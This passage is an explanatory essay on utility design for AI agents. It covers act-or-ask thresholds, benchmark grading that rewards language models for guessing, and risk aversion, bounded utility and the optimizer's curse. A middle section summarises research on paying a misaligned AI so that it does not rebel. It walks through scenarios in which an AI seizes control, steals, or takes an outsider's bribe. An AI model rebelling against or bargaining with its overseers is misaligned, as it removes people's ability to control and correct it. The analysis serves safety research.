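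The scale of payoffs matters for programs that stop searching early and use an estimate at the cutoff. In a game without chance, the evaluation function only has to rank positions correctly, but in backgammon, which uses dice, it also has to get the distances between their values right. A count of captured pieces, for example, might rank positions well but still greatly exaggerate the advantage of being six pieces ahead over being three ahead.

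If a designer asks people to choose between guaranteed outcomes, their answers reveal only the order of their utilities, as Zhu points out in *Uncertainty and Utilities*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides. To learn how far apart the utilities are, the designer has to ask about gambles.

### The threshold rule

If a game can end only in a win or a loss, any two payoffs lead to the same decisions, provided the win has the higher one. A third outcome adds one number that the designer has to get right.

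Call the utilities of the best, middle and worst outcomes $B$, $M$ and $W$. The agent can have the middle outcome for certain, or a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The gamble is better when

$$pB+(1-p)W>M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{M-W}{B-W}.$$

The fraction on the right is the gap between the worst and middle outcomes divided by the gap between the worst and best. For the pizza drone it is (6 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.6, which is the chance of a hot arrival that made the ridge and the valley equally good.

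The indifference method that gave lukewarm pizza a utility of 0.6 uses this rule in reverse. UC Berkeley's slides compare paying 50 dollars with a gamble that has a 0.999999 probability of no change and a 0.000001 probability of instant death. If someone is indifferent between the two, their utility for paying 50 dollars lies 0.999999 of the way from death to no change, so death is a million times as bad for them as losing 50 dollars. If a designer ranked the three outcomes correctly but spaced their utilities evenly, the agent would prefer a 49 percent chance of death to paying the 50 dollars.

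### Draws and winning margins

Chess tournaments usually award 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and 0 for a loss, so a player who can force a draw should gamble on a win-or-lose line only if it wins more than half the time. Awarding 3, 1 and 0 points instead would lower that threshold to one third. If only a win in the last round brings the title, a draw is worth no more than a loss, and any chance of winning is worth taking. If a draw is enough for the title, the player has no reason to gamble.

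Chess involves no chance, so a program that could search every game to its end would play equally well with any value for the draw between those of a loss and a win. The value begins to matter when the program has to average over results it cannot foresee. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the program can choose between a certain draw and a sharp line that it estimates will win 45 percent of the time, draw 10 percent and lose 45 percent. If a draw is worth 0.5, both options are worth 0.5. If a draw is worth 0.4, the sharp line is worth 0.49 and the program plays it, but if a draw is worth 0.6, the sharp line is worth 0.51 and the program takes the draw.

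A related problem arises in Go, where a game ends with a margin in points but normally only the winner counts. Near the end of a game, a program might have to choose between a solid move and an ambitious one. The solid move wins by one point with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses by one. The ambitious move wins by 30 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses by 10. The expected margin is 0.9 points for the solid move and 22 for the ambitious one, so a program that maximises expected margin plays the ambitious move and loses, on average, 15 more games in every hundred.

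Scoring games by margin still ranks every win above every loss, so with perfect search, a program that maximised its guaranteed margin would win every game it could force. But in an average, a 30-point win counts as much as thirty one-point wins. Here the chance of winning is the true utility and the margin is a misspecified proxy.

### Act or ask

For an AI agent, the middle outcome is often to stop and ask a person. Suppose a software agent has found a folder that looks like a duplicate. It can delete the folder or ask the owner first. A correct deletion has utility +1, a wrong one does damage and has utility $-D$, and asking has utility 0. If $p$ is the agent's probability that the deletion is correct, deleting has an expected utility of $p-(1-p)D$, so the agent should act when

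$$p>\frac{D}{1+D}.$$

| Damage $D$ | Act when $p$ exceeds | Expected utility of acting at $p$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −4.00 |

An agent that is 95 percent sure should delete the folder if $D$ is 1 or 9 and ask if $D$ is 99. In every row, a correct deletion is better than a question, and a question is better than a wrong deletion. Anyone would agree with this ranking, but it is compatible with every threshold between 0 and 1.

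Setting asking to 0 and success to 1 loses no generality, because a positive affine transformation can bring any three outcomes into this form. In the general notation,

$$D=\frac{M-W}{B-M}.$$

$D$ is therefore a ratio that depends on the loss from asking as well as the damage. Suppose the owner loses 100 minutes to a wrong deletion and one minute to a question. Then $D$ is 99/1 = 99, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 99 percent sure. If the owner is hard to reach and each question takes ten minutes, $D$ is 90/10 = 9 and the threshold falls to 90 percent, although the damage is the same.

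High thresholds also require the agent's probabilities to be very accurate. Going from $D$ = 9 to $D$ = 99 raises the threshold by only nine percentage points, but it cuts the tolerable error rate from one in ten to one in a hundred. With $D$ = 99, an agent that believes it is right 99.5 percent of the time will act. If it is actually right 98 percent of the time, it loses an average of 1.0 per action. A wrong $D$ also causes losses, and their size depends on how far the agent's chance of success is from the threshold.

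### How grading sets the threshold for language models

A language model faces the same choice when it can either answer a factual question or say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the threshold rule to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A wrong answer scores the same as abstaining, so $D$ is 0 and so is the threshold. Some answer always has a positive chance of being right, so guessing it has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a blind guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point.

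Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers simply as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may give "I don't know" a lower rating than a fair answer with factual errors. They argue that developers optimise their models for such scores, which helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Rewards in training can have the same defect. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only correctness, which often makes models' confidence less accurate. The paper adds to the reward a score for how well the model's stated confidence matches the result.

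The argument proves that a model maximising its test score should guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from grading. The same paper traces part of the problem to an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and cannot learn facts that follow no pattern.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$, the act-or-ask rule solved for $D$. It is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two thirds. If the test doesn't state a penalty, the question doesn't determine how cautious a model should be, and no single model will be best under all penalties unless it is always right.

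*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, shows how the penalty can reverse a ranking. The team gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

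o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini moves ahead once the penalty for an error exceeds 4.6/56, or about 0.08 of a point. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8 percent against 20.2 percent for o4-mini.

They found the same reversal when they tested a simple safeguard on four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The safeguard has a model produce two answers and abstain if they disagree. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised its score with a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models also lost accuracy and scored higher under the penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

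Other researchers use different numbers for the same purpose, and the threshold rule makes all the schemes comparable. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues drops the penalty and gives partial credit for abstaining. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies how to encourage models to abstain, gives 0.4 points for "I don't know" and takes off one point for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scales both the reward and the penalty with the threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to grade commercial systems that look up documents before they answer. The systems aren't told about the penalty, so the grades measure how cautious they are by default.

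| Scheme | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Equivalent $D$ | Answer when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kalai and colleagues, penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Kalai and colleagues, credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| *I-CALM* | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 2.33 | 0.7 |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | 1 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.15 | 0 | −0.85 | 5.67 | 0.85 |

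Two scoring schemes with the same $D$ on each question call for the same decisions, but they can rank models differently on a test that mixes thresholds. Suppose some questions have $D = 1$ and others have $D = 99$. If every correct answer earns 1 point, one mistake on a high-stakes question cancels 99 correct answers. If a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a mistake costs $t$, the same mistake costs 0.99, and two correct answers to low-stakes questions, at 0.5 each, offset it. The rankings can differ because the second scheme rescales questions by different factors, which is not a positive affine transformation of the total score.

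A single penalty is also a crude utility function, because some errors do more harm than others. According to the 2026 paper, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. The paper also notes that OpenAI's published specification for its models only ranks the outcomes, from a correct answer to no answer to a wrong one. As with the duplicate folder, this ranking doesn't determine the threshold.

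### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Stating a penalty helps only if models respond to it, and the evidence is mixed. Kalai and colleagues stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 to their four larger models, which abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

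In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, but the models hardly responded to it and answered almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that they should have answered only if nearly certain. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

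The researchers then decided for the models which answers to submit. They asked each model for its confidence and discarded any answer with confidence below $D/(1+D)$. This raised the average score of every model at penalties of 10 and above. With each score divided by $1+D$, GPT-5-nano improved from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. But all ten models stayed below zero, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence was much too high, so many wrong answers passed the threshold even though the rule was correct.

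The two studies used different models and questions, and the wording may also have mattered, since the prompts of Kalai and colleagues state the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the effect of wording on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the stakes. Without the line, some models answered up to 40 percent of the questions in a pattern that no fixed level of confidence could justify, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

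These failures could still have occurred because the models didn't know how likely they were to be right. To rule this out, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Moon's main models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none of the three studies covers the strongest models of autumn 2026.

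Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the models, after correcting their confidence using questions with known answers. This guarantees that a model never answers more questions when the threshold rises. But when the correction came from a different set of questions, the method scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the one-line instruction that had made the models abstain on nearly every question.

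## Risk aversion and very large payoffs

A choice between answering and abstaining has three outcomes, so the designer has one ratio to get right. When the outcomes are amounts of money or computing power, the designer has to choose a utility curve covering every amount. The curve's shape determines how much risk the agent will take for a large gain, and whether any gain is large enough to make it risk everything.

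### Concave utility

A utility function over resources is concave if each additional unit adds less utility than the one before. An agent with this function loses more utility from losing $50 than it gains from winning $50, so it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists call this risk aversion. The lottery-ticket holder with square-root utility was risk-averse, while an agent with linear utility is risk-neutral.

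One family of concave functions has the form

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the agent's wealth and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the degree of risk aversion. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and approaches 1 without reaching it. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 per dollar. Then \$100 has a utility of 0.632, and an even chance of \$100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.316, which is also the utility of a sure \$38. That sure amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the general formula for a gamble $X$:

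$$CE(X)=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha X}\right].$$

The agent would take a sure \$40 over this gamble, but it would take the gamble over a sure \$5. Raising the prize soon stops making much difference, because no prize has a utility above 1. An even chance of a prize is never worth more to this agent than $\ln 2/\alpha$, or about \$69, so it would choose a sure \$70 over an even chance of any prize, however large.

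"Constant" means that the agent's wealth does not affect which gambles it accepts. Adding a fixed sum $c$ to every outcome multiplies every difference in utility by $e^{-\alpha c}$, a positive affine transformation that leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Most other concave functions lack this property. With square-root utility and no other money, an agent values the even chance of \$100 at \$25. With \$10,000 in the bank, it values the same chance at \$49.94 and is almost risk-neutral.

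### Paying an AI not to rebel

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems toward a CARA function. The proposal is meant for a system whose goals turned out wrong, such as one that only wants to make paperclips. If it pursues that goal openly, people will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to escape human control and seize the world's resources. Regular payments, which it could spend on paperclips, would give it something to lose. How large would the payments have to be?

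Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it the whole universe. If its utility is linear in resources, a guaranteed payment has to exceed half the universe for the AI to prefer it to rebelling. If the AI thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise to pay, the payment has to exceed 50/51 of the universe, or about 98 percent.

Now give the AI a CARA function with $\alpha=0.01$. A failed rebellion and a broken promise both leave it with nothing, and a successful rebellion brings wealth so large that its utility is practically 1. Rebellion then has an expected utility of 0.5. Cooperating for a promised payment $x$ is better when

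$$0.51\left(1-e^{-\alpha x}\right)>0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e^{-\alpha x}<\frac{1}{51} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x>\frac{\ln 51}{\alpha}\approx \$393.$$

Thornley and MacAskill give the figure as about \$394. If the AI discounts future income at 10 percent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much. In general, if the AI assigns probability $p$ to payment and $s$ to a successful rebellion, the payment has to exceed

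$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-s}.$$

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Payment needed with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | \$81 |
| 50% | 60% | \$179 |
| 90% | 95% | \$294 |
| 50% | 51% | \$393 |
| 50% | 50.01% | \$852 |
| 50% | 50% or less | no payment is enough |

The proposal depends on the condition in the last row. Cooperation can never be worth more than $p$, so the AI has to think payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it does, a modest sum is usually enough, even when the two probabilities are close.

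The bound on utility matters as much as the concavity. An agent with square-root utility is also risk-averse, but it would give up a certain million dollars for a one-in-a-million chance of more than $10^{18}$ dollars. However much we offered to pay such an agent, a large enough prize would tempt it to rebel.

Risk aversion can vary widely. With $\alpha$ at one millionth, the AI is nearly risk-neutral over stakes of a thousand dollars, and the necessary payment rises to about \$3.9 million, or roughly \$1,000 a day. According to Forethought, that could still be affordable for a highly capable system.

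Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose the AI can steal \$10 with a 99 percent chance of success, or cooperate for a 51 percent chance of \$394. With $\alpha=0.01$, theft has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperation has 0.50, so the AI cooperates. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.072, it steals. Offering more money would not prevent the theft, since a payment with a 51 percent chance of arriving has an expected utility of at most 0.51. A more reliable promise would help, because if the AI thought payment was 90 percent likely, it would steal only if $\alpha$ exceeded about 0.24.

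### Objections to the proposal

An extremely powerful AI may be so sure a rebellion would succeed that no promise from humans could seem more reliable. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but reply that less powerful systems will come first and will have reasons to doubt that they would succeed, since an apparent opportunity to rebel might be a test. People could pay such systems to reveal their real goals or to work on safety. Suppose some safety research would lower an AI's chance of successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. A linear agent would want almost 2 percent of the universe in return for doing it, while the CARA agent would want \$1.99.

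A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that these deals would prevent warning shots, meaning failed early rebellions that might alert people to the danger. The reply was that an AI that accepts payment in exchange for compelling evidence of its own misalignment gives the same warning without the damage.

The paper argues that wages would add little to an AI's ability to rebel, because systems running companies and advising governments will have far more power from their jobs than from 10 cents a day. It concedes that an AI with no interest in resources might be safer still, but predicts that almost any goal will create such an interest and suggests that the interest is easier to shape than to remove.

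Outsiders could offer wages too. If the AI gives an outsider's promise at most a 50 percent chance of being kept, it would prefer a 51 percent chance of \$394 from its developers, even if the outsider offered the whole universe. But an outsider the AI trusts more than its developers could outbid them with a smaller offer. If the AI gave the outsider's promise a 60 percent chance, \$180 would be enough.

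Catastrophes are a harder case, because a CARA function has no lower limit. Suppose the AI values blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, with $w$ now standing for the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red. At $\alpha=0.01$, 2,000 red paperclips have a utility of about −485 million, so the AI might seize control to prevent such a disaster. In the paper's example, the chance of 2,000 red paperclips is 20 percent if the AI cooperates. It falls to 10 percent if the AI rebels, because a successful rebellion would prevent the disaster. But for 10.2 of the 20 percentage points under cooperation, the AI has been paid and can make 394 blue paperclips, which makes the disaster only about 1/51 as bad. Cooperation is therefore equivalent to a 9.8 + 10.2/51 = 10.0 percent chance of the full disaster, and the unrounded figure is just below the 10 percent for rebellion.

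The same reasoning determines when the AI would obey an instruction that raises the risk of a disaster. If it expects to have its payment in 90 percent of disasters, it will tolerate about a tenfold increase in the risk. If the initial risk is tiny, an instruction might multiply it by a thousand, and the AI would then obey only if it were more than 99.9 percent sure of payment. Thornley and MacAskill say this problem is still partly open and advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

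They also consider whether a sophisticated AI would reason its way out of such odd preferences. CARA agents satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on them. Many risk-averse agents refuse a favourable gamble once but would accept a thousand independent rounds of it, which gives them a reason to abandon their caution. CARA agents don't have this reason, because their certainty equivalents for independent gambles add together, so an agent that refuses one round also refuses a thousand.

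A final worry is that the AI's goals depend on unpredictable long-run effects of its actions, which it could control after a successful rebellion. In one calculation, where successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, allowing for any amount of variance from these effects raises the necessary payment from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips.

### Whether training can produce it

All of this assumes that developers can make an AI risk-averse. They can afford to train it on real gambles for small sums, but the caution has to carry over to a gamble for the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices and tested it on astronomical ones. Before this training, the model picked the safe "cooperate" option 2.45 percent of the time. That rose to about 65 percent with training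 on worked answers, and to 46 percent with training on pairs of better and worse answers instead. Adding questions with tied options to the worked answers gave the best result, about 67 percent.

This is real generalisation, but the model still failed to pick the safe option about a third of the time, and the stakes were hypothetical. Dhoot and colleagues print a sample question from the same benchmark that shows how simple a rule could pass. Option A pays \$28,000 with probability 0.86 and loses \$70,000 otherwise. Option B pays \$890,000 with probability 0.78 and loses the same amount otherwise. With $\alpha=0.01$, the loss carries so much weight that the gains hardly matter, and the right answer is whichever option makes the loss less likely. A model could learn that rule without learning anything like a CARA curve.

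Dhoot and colleagues instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families to act like it without seeing the description. The Gemma models took on the character much more readily than the Qwen models, but on questions about gambles close to the point of indifference, the larger Gemma model was too cautious every time. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate reward, which was an unintended side effect. Thornley is a co-author of both studies.

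A more ambitious idea in Forethought's paper is to pay an AI during ordinary reinforcement learning, in amounts that make its utility rise in proportion to its reward. Leaving out discounting, and with $A$ for the wealth accumulated so far, $r$ for the latest reward and $\beta$ for a scale that the trainer chooses, the payment is

$$P=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta r e^{\alpha A}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the first reward of 1 earns \$10.54 and the second earns \$11.78. The payments grow because each has to add another 0.1 of utility. The tenth payment would have to be infinite, so the trainer must cap the total reward. Under this rule, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected CARA utility. But an AI that ignored the money and cared only about reward would behave the same way during training, so good performance would not prove that the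 AI is risk-averse.

Current models are far from $\alpha=0.01$. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 give up only about 15 percent of a gamble's average payoff to avoid the risk, even at stakes of \$10 million.

### When utility has no upper limit

Suppose an agent with unbounded utility can choose either 100 units of utility for certain or a $10^{-9}$ chance of $10^{12}$ units. The gamble's expected utility is $10^{12}\times 10^{-9}=1{,}000$, ten times that of the certain option, so the agent takes the gamble and almost certainly gets nothing.

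This leaves the agent open to a simple scam. A stranger asks it to hand over its funds and promises $10^{12}$ units of utility in return. The agent can be 99.9999999 percent sure that he is lying and still prefer to pay. If it assigns a probability of $10^{-15}$ to his telling the truth, he can promise $10^{18}$ units instead. Scepticism protects the agent only if the probability it assigns shrinks at least as fast as the promised payoff grows, and the stranger can make the promise enormously larger by typing a few more characters. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* mentions it as a standard objection to letting tiny probabilities of enormous value dictate our actions.

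One might hope that a perfectly reasonable set of probabilities would solve the problem. A theorem by de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, rules this out for a large class of agents. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns a perception, and this continues forever. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. The theorem makes these assumptions:

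- The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce.
- A program can calculate a positive lower bound on each of those probabilities. Giving the environment of the $i$-th program a weight of at least $2^{-i}$ would do.
- Utility depends only on the agent's infinite sequence of perceptions.
- Utility is "computably unbounded" from above. That is, a program can look at finite beginnings of such sequences and find ones that guarantee utility above any number we name.

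Under these assumptions, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. It is undefined if utility is computably unbounded in both directions.

The proof constructs environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ computer programs prints before stopping. No program can compute $B$, and $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each $n$, de Blanc constructs an environment that is consistent with everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers perceptions worth at least $B(n)$. A short program can describe this environment, because it only has to run the program that prints $B(n)$ and then search for perceptions of sufficient value. The environment's probability therefore stays above some positive computable function of $n$. Since $B(n)$ exceeds the reciprocal of that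 function for infinitely many $n$, infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, and the sum cannot converge to a finite number.

The environments in this proof deliver the same perceptions whatever the agent does, but cancelling them out doesn't make two policies comparable either. Other programs could deliver the enormous payoff only if the agent hands over its funds, or only if it refuses, so infinitely many such terms favour each policy. The agent in the theorem therefore cannot rank any two policies by expected utility, including the drone's two routes. This is in one way worse than Pascal's mugging, because the victim of a mugging has a definite reason to pay.

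de Blanc calls the assumption about perceptions perhaps the most questionable, since it is like supposing that people care only about their perceptions of their families. An agent could also escape the theorem with a utility function that no program can compute, or by ruling out some computable environments. He suggests that bounding the utility function may be simplest. Ignoring tiny probabilities would work too if the agent considers only computable environments, because only finitely many of them can each have a probability above a given threshold.

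### The price of a bound

Both repairs have drawbacks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth $10^{50{,}000}$ years and works with a probability below $10^{-21}$.

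The paper calls anyone who takes every trade reckless, because for any sure payoff they would prefer an arbitrarily small probability of some larger one. It calls anyone who stops timid, because they refuse some tiny drop in probability however much the prize grows. The only other option is to give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the last but the final one isn't better than the first. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper bound and timid if it has one.

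An agent with the utility function $1-e^{-0.01w}$, where $w$ is years of life, would accept the first three trades, leaving it with a 0.997 probability of living 1,000 years. It would refuse the fourth, which offers 10,000 years at a probability 0.1 percent lower, and would still refuse if the offer were a billion years.

Beckstead and Thomas show that this refusal, though it may look sensible, leads to stranger consequences. Suppose the utility of $10^{10}$ happy years is very close to the upper limit, and the agent must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives $10^{10}$ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives $10^{80}$ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent chooses the first, because avoiding the extra second of misery matters more to it than gaining the extra happy years.

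A bound can also make choices depend on things the agent cannot affect. If the universe already contains so much good that its value is near the limit, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty achieves almost nothing, even if all that good happened long ago in another galaxy. It might seem that CARA escapes this objection, since a CARA agent ignores its existing wealth. But it only ignores wealth that is independent of the gamble. Suppose an agent with $\alpha=0.01$ will receive \$1,000 anyway if a coin lands heads. It can add either an unlimited sum on heads, or \$1,000 with a total probability of one in 10,000 on tails. The unlimited sum adds at most 0.5 × $e^{-10}$ ≈ 0.00002 to its expected utility and the long shot adds about 0.0001, so it chooses the long shot. (Recklessness also goes by the name of fanaticism, and Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*,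 examines the argument from distant places and times.)

Bounding the utility function also doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing improbable outcomes. In another example from Beckstead and Thomas, the inhabitants of a utopia have good evidence that their past was equally happy, though a conspiracy might have falsified the records. An agent near its upper limit of utility may prefer an action that helps a few people if the conspiracy is real over one that helps everyone if it isn't, even though the conspiracy is very unlikely. If there was no conspiracy, the world is already so good that further benefits add almost nothing to the agent's utility.

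An upper bound is also not enough by itself. The CARA function over paperclips has no lower bound, so if the AI thinks arbitrarily many red paperclips are possible, de Blanc's argument applies to the losses, and the AI's expected utility can be undefined or minus infinity. Adding a lower bound removes this problem but makes the agent seek risk in terrible situations. When its utility is already close to the lower bound, it will accept the possibility of a much worse outcome for a slightly better chance of escape. Beckstead and Thomas find this harder to accept than timidity about good outcomes.

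### The price of ignoring tiny probabilities

The other repair keeps utility unbounded and treats any probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. The simple version fails because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. An even chance of ten happy years is well above any reasonable threshold. But those years could go in so many slightly different ways that each has a probability below the threshold, and an agent that ignored them all would give the offer no value.

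Beckstead and Thomas therefore propose a better version called tail discounting. The agent sets aside the best and worst outcomes of each gamble, up to a fixed probability at each end, and averages over the rest. It considers the extremes only to break ties. This works however finely we divide the outcomes, but the agent's evaluations change abruptly at the threshold. It ranks a chance just below the threshold of creating $10^{80}$ good lives no higher than a chance just above it of creating one. With a threshold of 0.00001, the agent declines a long shot at that probability, but at a probability of 0.000011 a large enough prize still beats any sure payoff.

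The threshold creates a more practical problem for an agent that acts repeatedly. The drone should take the valley route, because on the ridge route it falls on a crowd once in a thousand flights. If it ignored the worst 0.2 percent of outcomes, it would value the ridge at 8 and choose it. Over a thousand ridge flights, the chance of at least one accident is 63 percent, which is too high for any sensible threshold to exclude. The agent therefore ignores the accident if it evaluates one flight at a time, but not if it evaluates the whole policy.

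Keeping unbounded utility and accepting recklessness also causes problems. A reckless agent should prefer some gambles to each of their possible results, so it would want to trade its winnings for a new gamble however well the first turned out. If infinite payoffs are possible, it prefers any chance of one to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine such agents who could build a utopia but instead spend nearly all their resources searching for infinite value, even though they are almost certain the search will fail.

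A single unbounded utility function can also make a mixture reckless. If an agent that is unsure what is valuable adds up several utility functions with positive weights, the total will normally be unbounded if any one of them is, however small its weight. This affects the proposal to pay AIs. Suppose training gives an AI the utility function $1-e^{-0.01w}+10^{-12}w$. In gambles that leave its wealth below \$1,000, the last term is negligible and the AI would look like a CARA agent, though tests with larger sums might expose the difference. But if rebelling offered a 50 percent chance of $10^{20}$ dollars, that chance would be worth 50 million units of utility to the AI, and a wage of 10 cents a day would no longer keep it from rebelling.

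## Why the option with the highest estimated utility disappoints

Whatever an agent's attitude to risk, it usually has to estimate each option's expected utility, and its estimates contain errors. If it takes the option with the highest estimate, it will on average get less than it expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased.

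In an example from Smith and Winkler's "The Optimizer's Curse" (2006), an agent chooses among three options that are all worth 0. Its estimate of each option is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the agent expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. This gap grows with the number of options.

| Options, all worth 0 | Average winning estimate, normal errors | Largest possible average, any error distribution |
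|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.78 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 |

The last column comes from a 1954 formula, $(M-1)/\sqrt{2M-1}$ for $M$ options. It also assumes independent errors with standard deviation 1, but they can have any distribution that all the options share. Going from ten options to a thousand about doubles the disappointment when errors are normal, but can increase it more than tenfold when there are rare, very large errors. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) extends the formula to errors that differ in size or are correlated.

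Unbiased estimates don't prevent this disappointment. Suppose two options are each worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two is −1 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and +1 otherwise, so its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the occasions on which the agent makes it, but it tends to be too high when it comes out highest, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to rank first.

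The effect weakens when one option really is much better than the rest. Smith and Winkler calculated this for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation of the noise apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At two standard deviations the figures are 0.21 and 92 percent. (These come from a correction published in 2007. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the two disappointments, because of an error in the simulation.)

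### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent already knows about options of that kind. Suppose the true values $\mu$ of such options follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, called the prior. The estimate $V$ equals $\mu$ plus an independent normal error with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $\mu$ given $V$ is proportional to

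$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(V-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is again a normal distribution, so its mean lies at its peak, where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

$$\frac{\mu-m}{\tau^2}=\frac{V-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

Solving for $\mu$ gives the corrected estimate,

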